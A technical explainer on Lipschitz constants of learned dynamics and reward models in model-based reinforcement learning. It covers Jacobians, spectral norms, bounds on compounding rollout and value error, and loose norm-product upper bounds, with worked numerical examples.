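# Lipschitz constants of learned dynamics and reward models: estimation, loose global bounds, and regularisers

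## What a Lipschitz constant is, and the models it is measured on

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. It matters in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to choose actions that earn reward, because some agents plan using a learned model of their environment. One neural network predicts what happens next, another predicts the reward, and the agent compares plans by their predicted outcomes. A small error in one prediction can disturb later predictions and shift the predicted reward. The size of these effects depends on how strongly the networks respond to small changes in their inputs, which Lipschitz constants measure.

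Take a function $f$ from a space with distance $d_1$ to a space with distance $d_2$. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definition:

$$K(f) = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{d_2(f(x), f(y))}{d_1(x, y)}$$

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. If it is finite, $f$ is Lipschitz. The sine function has constant 1. The function $x^2$ has no finite constant on the whole line, because its slope grows without limit, but on the interval from −3 to 3 its constant is 6. The value 6 is a local constant, the Lipschitz constant of the function restricted to a stated region. Some networks have only local constants. Self-attention, the core operation of transformer networks, generally has no finite constant over all inputs (see the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and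 O'Riordan, 2026), but it has one on any bounded ball.

### From pairs of points to the Jacobian

Nobody can check every pair of inputs to a network, so most methods work with the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. On a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's norm. Each small step along the straight line from $x$ to $y$ moves the output by at most the step's length times the Jacobian's norm at that point, so the distance between the two outputs is at most the distance from $x$ to $y$ times the largest norm on the line. No smaller constant works, because two very close inputs separated along the most sensitive direction at a point give a ratio of output distance to input distance as near to the norm there as one likes.

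The largest Jacobian norm over a region can be smaller than the Lipschitz constant there if the region is not convex. For example, on a region shaped like the letter C, a function that measures how far along the C a point lies has a slope of about 1 everywhere. Its Lipschitz constant is much larger, because the two tips are close together but have very different outputs. The codes that an image encoder produces may well form a set of this kind, in which case the largest Jacobian norm over those codes understates the constant on them.

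Many networks also have kinks. The ReLU function, which returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, has no derivative at zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, extended the equality to such networks, with any number of outputs and any choice of norms, though the region must still be convex. At a kink they use the generalised Jacobian, which consists of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of them. The norm of a weighted average is never larger than the largest norm among the matrices being averaged, so a search for the largest norm can skip the kinks, as *LipBaB* (2021) points out.

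Software can still compute the wrong slope at points where ReLU has no derivative. The expression $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at $x = 0$. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost no choice of weights leads to this failure.

### Singular values and the spectral norm

The Jacobian of a linear map is its own matrix, so one small matrix shows what "norm" means here:

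$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns the circle of vectors of length 1 into an ellipse whose half-axis lengths are the singular values. The vector $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes $(3, 9)/\sqrt{2}$, of length $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. The perpendicular vector $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes $(3, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, of length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The larger singular value, 6.71, is the spectral norm, which is the Lipschitz constant of $W$ in Euclidean distance. The eigenvalues of $W$ are 3 and 5, so even the larger eigenvalue underestimates the Lipschitz constant.

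The Lipschitz constant of $W$ depends on how distance is measured. It is 7, the largest column sum, when vectors are measured by the sum of their absolute coordinates, and 9, the largest row sum, when they are measured by their largest absolute coordinate. Asadi and colleagues list formulas for a weight matrix under all three distances. For $W$, these formulas give 8 for the sum of coordinates, 7.07 for Euclidean distance and 9 for the largest coordinate. The first two values are upper limits, and only the last is exact.

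### Compositions and sums

A network is a chain of simple functions, and the Lipschitz constants of those functions limit the constant of the network. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor of $K_g$, and $f$ by at most $K_f$, then $f$ applied after $g$ stretches them by at most $K_f K_g$. By the triangle inequality, the sum $f + g$ has a constant of at most $K_f + K_g$. Luo and colleagues prove both rules. A residual block, which adds its input $x$ to a learned correction $\varphi(x)$, therefore has a constant of at most $1 + K_\varphi$. ReLU and tanh have constant 1, and the sigmoid has constant 1/4.

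Both rules are inequalities. The map that applies $W$ twice has a Lipschitz constant of about 41.2, while the composition rule gives a bound of 45. The first application turns the vector that $W$ stretches most away from the direction of greatest stretch, so the second application stretches it less. The norm-product bound, which multiplies the constants of all the layers of a network, does not account for this misalignment at any layer.

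### The models an agent plans with

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In simple tasks, the state is a short list of physical quantities. Asadi and colleagues trained such a model for Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They used 15,000 recorded transitions, each containing a state, an action and the next state.

When the agent sees images, the model usually works in a latent space, a space of learned codes. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes such a model. Each observation in the paper's Atari games has 33,600 pixel values, though the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong. An encoder turns each observation into a code, and two further functions predict the reward and the next code. Training reduces the difference between predicted and observed reward, and the distance between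 the predicted and actual distributions of next codes. The reward and transition functions have separate Lipschitz constants. The reward constant is in units of reward per unit of latent distance, and the transition constant compares latent distances before and after a step.

A reward model can learn from rewards observed in the environment, as in DeepMDP. It can also learn from demonstrations, by searching for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour does well, or from preferences, where people pick the better of two outcomes or chatbot responses and the network learns to score the chosen one higher. Comparisons don't determine the score's zero point, and its scale is a convention of the training loss. A Lipschitz constant for text also requires choosing a distance, because words have no natural one. The usual choice is the distance between the vectors that represent the words inside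 the network.

The value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from a state, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 20 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.36.

Many dynamics models are stochastic and predict a probability distribution over next states. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. A stochastic model's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $K$ such that the Wasserstein distance between its predictions from any two states is at most $K$ times the distance between the states. Asadi and colleagues motivate this choice of measure with an example in which the environment randomly adds or subtracts $c_1$, but the model predicts that the amount is $c_2$. The Wasserstein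 distance between the two outcomes is $|c_1 - c_2|$, which is small when the model is nearly correct. Two common alternatives, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation, are infinity and 1 respectively for any error, however small.

### Rollouts, planners, and two kinds of sensitivity

To predict more than one step ahead, the agent repeatedly feeds the dynamics model's output back into it, producing a rollout. A planner then searches for actions whose rollout ends well, for instance close to a goal. The cross-entropy method, still a common choice, samples many action sequences, rolls each one out, refits its sampling distribution to the best of them and repeats. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) uses it within model predictive control, in which the agent carries out the first part of a plan and then replans. Gradient planners instead differentiate the final outcome with respect to the actions,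 backpropagating through every step of the rollout.

Each step has two Jacobians, one for the state input and one for the action input. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) keeps them visibly apart with dynamics of the form

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + M(z_t)\, a_t$$

where $z$ is the latent state and $a$ the action. The action Jacobian is $M(z_t)$, and the state Jacobian is $A$ plus the derivative of $M(z_t)a_t$ with respect to $z_t$. By the chain rule, the effect of one action on the final state is its action Jacobian multiplied by the state Jacobian of every later step. The action's own Jacobian enters once, while the state Jacobian enters over and over, which is why the growth of error over a plan turns mainly on sensitivity to the state. Asadi and colleagues accordingly define the constant of a dynamics model over pairs of states with the action held fixed, and take the worst case over actions.

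Low sensitivity to actions is a problem for planning, because a model that barely responds to them predicts nearly the same outcome for every plan and gives the planner little basis for choosing one. *ATM* (2026) diagnoses this failure by examining whether latent transitions still carry distinguishable information about the action that produced them.

Sensitivity to the state causes the opposite problem. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) let the planner adjust intermediate states. They found that a tiny change to a state far from the goal could make the model predict arrival at the goal in a single step, with the action set to zero. They liken this to the small perturbations that make image classifiers mislabel images, and attribute it to high Lipschitz constants, though they support this with worked examples and did not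 measure the constants. Their planner mostly blocks gradients through the state input and keeps those through the action input, which they found better behaved.

### The number depends on the units

Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the reward model's Lipschitz constant tenfold but leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. The constant also depends, less obviously, on the units of each input. If a reward rises by 2 per metre of position and by 1 per radian of angle, its Euclidean constant is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$. If position is recorded in centimetres instead, the same reward has slopes of 0.02 and 1, and its constant is about 1.00.

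For a dynamics model, inputs and outputs share a space, so rescaling all the coordinates by one common factor cancels out. Rescaling a single coordinate does not. Consider a toy model in which the next position is half the current position plus twice the velocity, and the next velocity is half the current one. With velocity in metres per second its matrix is the first of these two, and with velocity in decimetres per second it is the second:

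$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The spectral norms are about 2.12 and 0.61. A map with a constant below 1 is a contraction, which brings every pair of points closer together. If the constant is above 1, at least some pairs move apart. So this model expands some distances in one set of units and contracts all distances in the other. No change of coordinates can reduce the norm of a linear map below the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue, which is 0.5 here. *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics* (2024) relies on a more general fact about coordinate changes in continuous-time systems, which is that a contracting system remains contracting under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates if the way of measuring distance changes accordingly.

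Latent spaces make the problem worse, because training can settle on almost any scale for the codes. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) points out that multiplying all features by $a$ and having the predictor first divide by $a$ leaves every prediction the same but changes the Lipschitz bound from $\kappa$ to $\kappa/a$. Reward constants of 5 in one latent space and 50 in another therefore don't show which reward model is smoother. In its Bike Sharing experiment, the same paper partly corrects for this by dividing the features by the median distance between the feature vectors of 32 training examples.

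The same caution applies to encoders. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) estimates a constant of 20.77 for a standard variational autoencoder on the simulated walking robot Walker2d, and treats the relative sizes of such estimates as reliable for comparing methods. That comparison is reliable only to the extent that the methods' latent spaces have similar scales.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds, and four quantities

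The Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the ratio of output distance to input distance for any pair of inputs. Sampling pairs therefore gives a lower bound, which is too low whenever the sample misses the place where the model is steepest. A proof based on the model's weights can give an upper bound, which is reliable but may be far too high. One pair with too high a ratio is enough to show that a model is too sensitive, but ruling this out for all inputs requires an upper bound.

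In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) sampled 240 random pairs of latent states, rolled each pair 20 steps forward, and recorded the 95th percentile of the ratios between final and initial distance. For a model of Moving-MNIST, a set of videos of drifting digits, this figure fell from 4.96 to 1.01 when training also penalised disagreement over many steps, and four of six training runs ended below 1. For the Pendulum task it fell only from 2.51 to 1.74, and for CartPole it stayed near 3. These ratios cover 20 steps, so 1.74 corresponds to an average stretch of about 3% per step. As Bhand and Joshi acknowledge, a figure below 1 would still not prove contraction, because one sampled pair in twenty lies above the percentile and the unsampled pairs have not been tested.

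A tiny network with one input keeps the remaining terms straight:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

The sum rule gives $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$, which is a global bound, a proven upper limit on the slope over all inputs. The slope is 3 between 0 and 1, then 1 between 1 and 2, and 0 everywhere else, so the true Lipschitz constant is 3. The local constant on the region from 1 to 5 is 1. A rollout that starts at 3 moves to 4 and stays there. The slope is 0 at both points, so the rollout's realised sensitivity, the response to small changes at the inputs the model actually receives, is 0.

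## How the constants enter bounds on planning error

Lipschitz constants bound how fast small one-step errors can grow over a rollout. The main result, a theorem by Asadi and colleagues, covers both stochastic and deterministic models.

### From one-step error to n-step error

The model's one-step error is the Wasserstein distance between its predicted next-state distribution and the true one. We assume this error is at most $\Delta$ for every state and action. The model and the environment start from the same state distribution and follow the same fixed sequence of actions. After $n$ steps, the model predicts a distribution $\hat p_n$, the environment produces $p_n$, and the Wasserstein distance between them is $\delta_n$. Because the starting distribution is the same, $\delta_1 \le \Delta$.

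The proof gets from step $n-1$ to step $n$ by way of a third distribution, the one the model would predict if it started from the true $p_{n-1}$. This differs from $\hat p_n$ only because the model received a different input. The two inputs are $\delta_{n-1}$ apart, so the outputs are at most $K_{\text{model}}\,\delta_{n-1}$ apart. It differs from $p_n$ only because the model is not the environment, which accounts for at most $\Delta$. By the triangle inequality,

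$$\delta_n \le K_{\text{model}}\,\delta_{n-1} + \Delta$$

Applying this repeatedly gives $\Delta$, then $\Delta(1+K_{\text{model}})$, then $\Delta(1+K_{\text{model}}+K_{\text{model}}^2)$, and so on. The third distribution could equally be the one the environment would produce from the predicted $\hat p_{n-1}$. The same steps then give the same sum with the environment's constant $K_{\text{env}}$. Both bounds hold, so

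$$\delta_n \le \Delta \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} K^i, \qquad K = \min(K_{\text{model}}, K_{\text{env}})$$

With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound comes to:

| $K$ | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.061 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 10.2 | 335,544 |

When $K$ is below 1, old errors fade and the bound never exceeds $\Delta/(1-K)$, which is 0.1 in the top row. At $K = 1$ the errors add up, and above 1 they grow geometrically. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes the same three regimes for latent models. In the bottom row, the error from the first step accounts for half of the 25-step total. If the state space is one unit across, no error can exceed 1, so the bound in the bottom row is uninformative from the seventh step on.

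A Lipschitz constant of 2 can arise even in a gridworld. Asadi and colleagues build a stochastic model from a set of deterministic functions. At each step, the model draws one function at random, with probabilities that depend on the action but not the state. The model's constant is at most the largest constant among those functions. In their gridworld example, there is one function for each direction of movement. If a wall blocks movement from one of two neighbouring cells but not the other, a move can increase the distance between two positions from 1 grid step to 2. The functions therefore have constant 2, and the bound roughly doubles at every step, although the size of the grid limits the real error.

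### When the bound is exact

Asadi and colleagues prove that the bound cannot be improved in general. In their example, the state is a single number, the environment is $T(s) = Ks$, and the model is $\hat T(s) = Ks + \Delta$. After $n$ steps the two differ by exactly $\Delta\sum K^i$, because each step adds an error in the same direction and every later step multiplies that error by $K$.

They describe the bound as tight for deterministic linear models, but their example has only one dimension, and with more dimensions the bound can be far too large. Take the toy model of position and velocity from the previous section, with velocity in metres per second. Its spectral norm is 2.12, so for $\Delta = 0.01$ and 25 steps the theorem's bound on the error is more than 1.2 million. In a linear system, the final error is a sum of one-step errors, each multiplied by a power of the matrix. The norms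 of those powers are 1, 2.12, 2.03, 1.51, 1.00, 0.63 and falling. They add up to about 9.2, so the error can't exceed 0.092. The theorem raises the worst single-step stretch to powers up to 24, but this system can't stretch the same error that much even twice in a row.

### From state error to value error

What a planner needs is an accurate prediction of reward. The Wasserstein distance has a second, equivalent definition that supplies the link: it is the largest difference in average output that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can show between the two distributions. If the reward has constant $K_R$, the expected rewards at step $n$ therefore differ by at most $K_R\,\delta_n$. Discounting these differences and summing them gives the value bound of Asadi and colleagues:

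$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma K_R \Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}$$

The proof covers a process with a single action and a reward that depends only on the state. The bound holds when $K$ is below $1/\gamma$, which is exactly when the series converges. The dynamics may therefore expand distances a little, as long as discounting outpaces the expansion. At $\gamma = 0.95$, $K$ must be below about 1.053. With $K_R = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound is then 1.3 for $K = 0.9$, 3.8 for $K = 1$ and 76 for $K = 1.05$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 20, so a bound of 76 is useless. A planner that adds up only the first 25 rewards has a finite bound for any $K$, for example about 3.0 at $K = 1.1$.

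The bound is also exact in the one-dimensional example if the reward is $K_R s$ and the start is $s = 0$. The true state stays at 0, and the predicted state moves away from it by the full $\Delta\sum K^i$.

A small Wasserstein error helps only if nearby states earn similar rewards. In simulations with ten-state processes, Asadi and colleagues found that this error tracked value error closely when a state's reward was its index, but had no advantage over other measures when rewards were random.

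So far both values use the true reward. If the agent also learns the reward, with an error of at most $\epsilon_R$ everywhere, the bound gains a term $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted sum of a constant error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) restates a classical result that contains the same term. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward error of 0.01 adds at most 0.2 to the bound. The term has no factor of $K$ because the predicted reward is never fed back into the rollout.

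The constant $K_R$ can come from either the true reward or the reward model. It belongs to the true reward if the bound compares the two rewards at the predicted states, and to the reward model if the bound compares them at the true states, where data exist. A smooth reward model is therefore useful even when the true reward is not smooth, because with the second comparison the model's accuracy matters only at states that really occur.

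### The constant of the value function

A third theorem of Asadi and colleagues concerns the value function that a planner computes by value iteration, which repeatedly sets the value of each state and action to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If the current estimate has Lipschitz constant $L$, the next has at most $K_R + \gamma K L$. When $\gamma K < 1$, the repeated update settles at

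$$L_V \le \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K}$$

$K$ is the constant of whichever dynamics the planner uses. If it plans with a learned model, $K$ is that model's constant, and a smooth environment does not lower the bound. With $K_R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound on $L_V$ is 6.9 for $K = 0.9$, 20 for $K = 1$ and 400 for $K = 1.05$. The theorem covers updates that take the maximum or the mean over actions, among others. It does not cover the Boltzmann average, which weights actions by the exponential of their value, because that average can itself expand differences in the action values.

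The formula no longer applies once $\gamma K$ reaches 1, but the value function can still be continuous. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) gives a weaker guarantee, Hölder continuity, which means that the values of two states at distance $d$ differ by at most a constant times $d^{\beta}$. For $K > 1/\gamma$, the exponent is $\beta = \ln(1/\gamma)/\ln K$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, it is 0.54 for $K = 1.1$ and 0.074 for $K = 2$. Bringing two states a hundred times closer therefore shrinks the bound on their difference in value about 12-fold for $K = 1.1$ but only 1.4-fold for $K = 2$. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) proves a similar result for state–action values, provided the environment and the policy are Lipschitz and the state and action spaces are bounded.

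Even this can be too pessimistic, because $K$ describes the worst single step. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) instead uses the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the long-run exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. The value function is Lipschitz at a state if $\lambda < -\ln\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the toy model of position and velocity has $\gamma K \approx 2.01$, so it is far from meeting the one-step condition $\gamma K < 1$. But its nearby trajectories converge in the long run, with $\lambda = \ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, which is well below the Lyapunov threshold of $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$.

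### What the minimum of the two constants implies

The $K$ in the n-step bound is the smaller of the environment's and the model's Lipschitz constants. If the environment is smooth and the one-step error bound $\Delta$ holds everywhere, a rough model therefore does not loosen the bound. Let the environment be $T(s) = 0.9s$ and the model $\hat T(s) = 0.9s + 0.01\sin(110s)$. The ripples give the model a slope of up to 2, but its one-step error never exceeds 0.01. The environment's constant is 0.9, so the 25-step bound is 0.093. A model without the ripples but with the same one-step error would get the same bound.

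The proof's weak point is the assumption that the one-step error is bounded everywhere. Its two versions need that bound at different states. The version that uses the environment's constant needs the model to be accurate at the states it predicts, so *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes a bound on the error over all states and actions that the rollouts visit. Some of those states may never occur in reality, so recorded transitions can't confirm the assumption. The version that uses the model's constant needs the model to be accurate only along the true trajectory. *ATLAS* (2026) states its lemma in this form and requires the model to be Lipschitz only on the true and predicted states being compared. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) does much the same, and describes its constants as conditional on the rollouts considered, not as measured global properties. *Predictive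 but Not Plannable* (2026) assumes accuracy over the whole rollout region, but its proof uses the assumption only at true states.

A model can be accurate to within 0.01 on all its data and still predict that any state just outside the data will jump to the far side of the state space. Its error there is huge, so the bound is loose even if the environment's Lipschitz constant is small. Limiting the model's own constant would have ruled out the jump. The reason to smooth a dynamics model is therefore to limit its errors away from the data.

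The model's constant even allows an average error in place of the worst one. An identity that Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses as a starting point expresses the difference in expected return through one-step differences in the model's own value function, averaged over the states and actions the policy meets in the real environment. If that value function has constant $L_V$, the return error is at most

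$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L_V \times (\text{average one-step error})$$

Substituting $L_V = K_R/(1-\gamma K_{\text{model}})$ recovers the value bound of Asadi and colleagues exactly, except that $\Delta$ is replaced by an average over real experience, which is much closer to what a training loss measures. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) takes this approach and assumes a value for $L_V$, which it calls a strong assumption. Gelada and colleagues' bound on the gap between real and latent values also depends on the Lipschitz constant of the latent value function.

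A model with a small constant may be unable to fit an environment with a large one, as Luo, Xu and colleagues point out. If two states a distance $d$ apart lead to outcomes $K_{\text{env}}\,d$ apart, and the model can separate them by only $K_{\text{model}}\,d$, then it misplaces at least one outcome by at least $(K_{\text{env}} - K_{\text{model}})\,d/2$. With $d = 0.1$, $K_{\text{env}} = 2$ and $K_{\text{model}} = 1$, the one-step error is at least 0.05. A smooth model with this minimum error has a worse bound than a rough model with constant 2 and error 0.01 for rollouts of two to four steps (0.20 against 0.15 at four), but a better one from five steps on (0.25 against 0.31). *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) calls environment constants above 1 the norm for chaotic systems and for manipulation with a lot of contact. This trade-off would also fit Asadi and colleagues' finding that an intermediate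 limit on the weights worked best in Cart Pole and Pendulum.

### Fixed plans and reacting policies

The n-step theorem holds for a fixed sequence of actions, so it suits a planner that compares complete sequences. If every candidate's predicted return is within $E$ of its true return, the plan with the highest predicted return is at most $2E$ worse than the best candidate, because the planner may overrate its choice by $E$ and underrate the best plan by $E$. This bound requires $\Delta$ to cover all the candidates, including unusual action sequences absent from the recorded data.

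A policy that reacts to the state adds another channel for error. The policy sees a slightly wrong predicted state, picks a slightly different action from the one it would pick in reality, and so pushes the two trajectories further apart. If the dynamics have constant $K_s$ for the state and $K_a$ for the action, and the policy has constant $K_\pi$, the combined constant is at most

$$K_s + K_\pi K_a$$

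The sum $K_s + K_\pi K_a$ replaces $K$ throughout. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the matching constant for the value function. The condition becomes $\gamma(K_s + K_\pi K_a) < 1$, and the reward's constant also gains a term for the action. With $K_s = 0.9$, $K_a = 0.5$ and $K_\pi = 2$, the sum is 1.9, and the 25-step bound for $\Delta = 0.01$ rises from 0.093 to over 100,000.

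*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) instead uses one constant $L_f$ for the state and action together. Under the usual definition of a Lipschitz policy, the combined constant of the dynamics and policy is then $L_f\sqrt{1+K_\pi^2}$, though the paper prints $K_\pi$ without the square. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bounds the return error of a model corrected with recorded transitions. The bound contains $\sqrt{L_f^2 + K_\pi^2}$ raised to the power of the rollout length, but it is also proportional to the spread of the policy's actions, so it is zero for a deterministic policy.

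In all these formulas, feedback can only increase the constant, although controllers are often meant to stabilise the system. For the dynamics $s' = 1.2s + a$ and the policy $a = -0.5s$, the formula gives $1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7$, but the combined system is $s' = 0.7s$, a contraction. The formula overestimates the constant because adding Lipschitz constants ignores the sign of the policy's response. Where possible, it is better to bound the constant of the dynamics and policy as a single function.

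### Bounds without a Lipschitz constant

The older "simulation lemma" contains no Lipschitz constant at all. Luo, Xu and colleagues give it for rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ and a transition error $\epsilon_m$, the largest sum of absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities:

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_m R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}$$

Half of $\epsilon_m$ is the total variation distance, which can be read as the chance that the model's next state and the real one differ when the two are paired to agree as often as possible. If that chance is 1% per step, the rollout has at most a 25% chance of leaving the true trajectory within 25 steps, whatever the dynamics. How far it strays doesn't matter, because the reward is bounded.

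Apart from its reward-error term, the simulation lemma is a special case of the bound of Asadi and colleagues. If the distance between any two different states is 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, no dynamics can increase it, and a reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $R_{\max}$. Substituting $K = 1$, $K_R = R_{\max}$ and $\Delta = \epsilon_m/2$ into their bound gives the first term of the lemma.

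The lemma's drawback is that total variation, as noted in the previous section, treats a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong. If a deterministic model is off by a millimetre everywhere, with $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the lemma only bounds the value error by 380, although no value can exceed 20.

Papers describe the error's growth differently partly because they count its factors differently. Luo, Xu and colleagues call the growth quadratic in the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. Jiang calls it linear, because he folds one of the two factors into the largest possible value, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. He thinks linear growth is the best possible in general, and that many model-free methods do no better. He suggests that learned models have a bad reputation for compounding errors because of the one-step error itself. Practitioners usually train a deterministic predictor on squared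 distance, which does not make total variation small and is justified only if the value function is smooth. He cites linear control, where value functions are quadratic, as one setting where this loss works. Even quadratic functions are Lipschitz only on bounded regions, since their slopes grow without limit.

A bound can also depend on an assumption about a Lipschitz constant that does not appear in it. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error in an undiscounted sum of $H$ rewards using only the reward's constant and the average one-step errors. The proof uses a lemma that the $H$-step value function has a constant of at most $H$ times the reward's. This can fail when the dynamics expand distances. For $s' = 2s$ with reward $s$, the sum of three rewards is $s + 2s + 4s = 7s$, which has constant 7, while the lemma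 allows at most 3.

One proposal is to train a separate function for each number of steps ahead, always starting from the real first state, so that no prediction becomes an input to the dynamics model. The resulting bound adds up the errors of these functions without amplifying them, although the proof assumes that the policy acts alike at the true and predicted states. With look-ahead of up to 8 steps on Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, averaged over 100 runs, the multi-step model consistently matched or beat the one-step model. However, the environment can still expand the distance between states. If one step can double a distance, 25 steps can multiply it by 33 million, and the function that predicts 25 steps ahead has to fit a map that steep. *Beyond Myopic World Models*, which also favours direct prediction, acknowledges that the error of this approach may grow with the horizon for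 similar reasons.

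## Upper bounds that hold for every input

The error bounds in the previous section depend on the model's Lipschitz constant $K$, which is unknown for a trained network. A guarantee therefore needs a tight global upper bound on $K$. At a discount factor of 0.95, the value bound requires $K$ below about 1.053, so a method that returns 3 when the true constant is 1 cannot establish the guarantee.

### The norm-product bound

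A plain feedforward network alternates weight matrices $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_\ell$ with an activation function such as ReLU. ReLU has constant 1, so in Euclidean distance the norm-product bound for such a network is

$$K(f) \le \|W_0\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2 \cdots \|W_\ell\|_2$$

Biases do not affect the bound, because they shift both inputs by the same amount. If a dynamics model takes the concatenated state and action as input, a fixed action also acts as a bias. Deleting the action columns of $W_0$ therefore gives a bound on the model's sensitivity to the state that holds for every action.

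The usual way to find a spectral norm is power iteration. It starts from a random vector $v$ and repeats

$$u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|}$$

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector $v$ by $W$ and then $W^\top$, rescaling it to unit length each round, and $\|Wv\|$ approaches the largest singular value $\sigma_1$. Each round shrinks the part of $v$ along the second singular direction by a factor of $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$ relative to the first, so convergence is fast unless the two values are nearly equal. For an $m \times n$ matrix, a round takes about $2mn$ multiplications, twice what the layer needs to process one input. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, that is 2 million, while a full singular value decomposition takes more than a billion. For a convolutional layer, each round applies the convolution and its transpose, without building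 the matrix.

On the matrix $W$ of the first section, starting from $v = (1, 0)$, the estimates are 5, 6.672 and 6.7077, and the true value is 6.7082. They all lie below it, as they must, since no unit vector is stretched by more than the spectral norm. A product of power-iteration estimates is therefore not strictly a proven bound, though after enough rounds the shortfall is usually tiny. Anyone who wants a certificate can compute the singular values in full, or use the inequality

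$$\|W\|_2 \le \left(\operatorname{tr}\,(W^\top W)^k\right)^{1/(2k)}$$

which approaches the spectral norm from above. For the same matrix it gives 7.07 at $k=1$, 6.73 at $k=2$ and 6.7083 at $k=4$.

How loose the product can be is easiest to see on a network with two neurons:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The first weight matrix is the column $(2, 1)$, with norm $\sqrt5$, and the second is the row $(1, -1)$, with norm $\sqrt2$. The product of the norms is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. But $f(x)$ is 0 for negative $x$ and $x$ for positive $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

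Part of this excess depends only on how the weights are scaled. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for any positive $c$, the first term equals $\sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,x)$. Both weight matrices then have norm $\sqrt3$, and the product falls to 3. Writing the term as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2000x)/1000$ instead raises the product to about 2,000 without changing $f$. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large norm products, and suggest searching for the rescaling that gives the smallest product. The search also works for tanh and other activations whose slope never exceeds 1. For these, the scaling factors enter the calculation of the bound but leave the weights unchanged, because a positive diagonal matrix and its inverse cancel around each layer's diagonal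 matrix of slopes.

### Exact computation is hard

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also give fast methods for a large class of problems that seem to have none. Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, notes that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Exact computation is infeasible for networks of practical size.

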